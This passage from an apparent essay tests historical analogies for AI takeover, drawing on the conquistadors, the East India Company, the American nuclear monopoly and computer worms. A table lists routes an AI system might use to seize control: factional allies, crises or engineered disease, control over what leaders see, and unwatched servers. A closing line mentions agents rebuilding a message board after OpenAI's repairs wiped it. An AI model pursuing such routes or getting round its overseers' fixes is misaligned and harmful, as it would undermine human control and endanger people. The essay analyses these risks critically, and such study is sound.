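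Sharman may underrate what deference can lead to. The English East India Company spent its first century and a half in India mostly as a trader that needed rulers' permission. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal with the help of his own commanders. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, and the money helped pay for an army that went on to conquer much of India. The Company had become strong by the time it stopped asking for permission. Its rise looks more like the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe than like Cortés's conquest, though it also took a good deal of fighting.

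Kokotajlo at first accepted that disease mattered and limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. Afonso's case supports the broader conclusion, since he had no epidemic to help him. It doesn't settle the matter, because taking ports is much easier than ruling the empires behind them. Even if disease had killed nine tenths of the Aztecs, the survivors would have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. But an empire that loses nine tenths of its people probably loses more than nine tenths of its strength, because commanders die, harvests fail and people don't know whom to obey.

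On this evidence, Restall's explanation is stronger for Mexico and Peru. It doesn't refute Kokotajlo's claim that a small group can win with a modest lead, but it implies that the target must already be divided. It also helps a great deal if something else is destroying the target.

### What an AI system could have

| What helped the conquerors | What an AI system might have instead |
|---|---|
| Allies with their own enemies | Companies, parties or governments that want its help against rivals |
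| Disease | A war or some other crisis, or a disease that it had helped to create |
| Steel swords | Better hacking and planning, but no advantage in a physical fight |
| A captured emperor | Control of what a leader sees, or of a system that officials obey |
| A sea that rulers neglected | Servers that nobody watches closely |
| More ships from Europe | More copies, as long as it has chips to run them |

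Allies are the easiest of these to imagine. People already compete to have the best AI on their side, and a losing faction might accept an AI's help without asking many questions. Its reasoning would resemble that of the Tlaxcalans, who sided with the Spanish strangers because their old enemy, the Aztecs, seemed worse.

The Spaniards became the greater danger to their native allies because the balance of numbers changed. Settlers kept coming from Spain while epidemics killed much of the native population, and over decades the Spaniards could break their treaties with people they had once needed. An AI system could multiply much faster than settlers, but its human allies would not be dying in an epidemic, and they would own the buildings where it ran.

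Knowledge would be more evenly shared between an AI system and humans than it was between the Spanish and the Aztecs in 1519. The Aztecs had never heard of Cortés, and there is no sign that the Incas knew what had happened in Mexico, while Pizarro could learn from Cortés's success. People can now learn from centuries of history and a large literature on AI takeover. An AI system has read the same books but has no experience of conquest. Kokotajlo grants this and suggests that greater intelligence could make up for the lack of experience. That may be right for a superintelligence, but it is a large assumption about an early system that is only slightly better than its opponents.

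### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from August 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, but it did not come to dominate the world. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. Communists were close to winning the civil war in China when the monopoly ended.

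One explanation is that the American nuclear lead was smaller than it looked. The historian David Alan Rosenberg used declassified records to show that the United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. None was ready to use, because assembling one took 39 people more than two days. About 30 aircraft could carry them.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The country had kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people. The United States had also sent most of its soldiers home by 1949, and the Soviet army might have responded to the bombing by overrunning much of Western Europe.

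Restraint is another explanation for why the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. The American public was tired of fighting, and President Harry Truman kept the bombs under civilian control and was reluctant to use them again. Some people did want to use the monopoly, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

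American leaders also didn't know how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date was the middle of 1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month, after spies had passed on details of the American design. A country that believes it has four more years to build up its strength has little reason to take a big risk right away.

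If restraint was the main reason the United States didn't force the Soviet Union to surrender, the case offers little reassurance, because an AI system that wanted control might not share Truman's reluctance. The committee's report suggests that restraint wasn't the main reason. For most of those four years, the United States probably couldn't have forced a surrender without losses it would have found unacceptable, even if it had wanted to. By the time the United States had hundreds of bombs, the Soviet Union had its own.

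An AI developer or system could be in the same position, with a large lead in one ability but too few ways to use it before others caught up. The comparison is weaker if AI can do AI research, because it might then increase its own lead, whereas having atomic bombs did not help American physicists build more of them faster. Atomic bombs are also a poor way to control people day to day, because they can't be used to read mail, run ministries or work out who is planning to resist.

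### How much the analogies can support

Most of these cases are famous because they succeeded. Little is written about worms that spread to only 50 computers, and Kokotajlo began with two of the most successful conquerors in history. He denies choosing them unfairly and says the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. Restall says failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, citing early attempts on Yucatán and a disastrous journey into the Amazon. They differ partly because Kokotajlo is considering the two largest empires, both of which fell, while Restall is counting expeditions.

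Because of this selection, the conquests are bad evidence about how often a small lead is enough, but they still show that it can be. Many attempts with poor odds can also make at least one success likely. If each of 20 expeditions has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This assumes that nobody learns from the failures. If each failure halved the next expedition's chance, the total would stay below 10% however many set out. Native peoples who lived far apart had little chance to learn from one another's victories over the Spaniards, whereas companies and governments can learn from one another's AI incidents if someone discloses them.

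The electricity example has its own selection problem, because David wanted to explain a delay and so chose a slow technology that eventually transformed industry. Comin and Hobijn's sample is broader, but it includes only technologies that mattered enough for countries to keep records of them.

| Case | Tool or agent | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | Tool | Factories can take decades to reorganise around a technology, then change quickly |
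| Horizon | Tool | A flawed system can do lasting harm if powerful people trust it |
| Morris worm and Conficker | Tools that spread on their own | Reaching many computers is much easier than controlling them |
| Spanish and Portuguese conquests | People | A small group can sometimes win, usually with local allies |
| Nuclear monopoly | Tool of a government | A large lead in one weapon may not be enough to dominate |

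No tool in the table has ever taken control of people for itself, but none of them could make a plan, so this would be true whether or not an AI system could take control. The conquests are also limited as evidence, because the conquerors could make plans but also had the advantages of being human. Cortés, for example, could eat local food, marry into local families and claim to speak for a king.

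A tool doesn't adapt to resistance unless someone improves it. The subpostmasters faced both Horizon's faults and managers who kept defending the system, and the Conficker worm's makers had to write new versions to keep up with the people fighting it. The agents of July 2026 adapted a little on their own, building a new message board after OpenAI's repairs wiped the old one.
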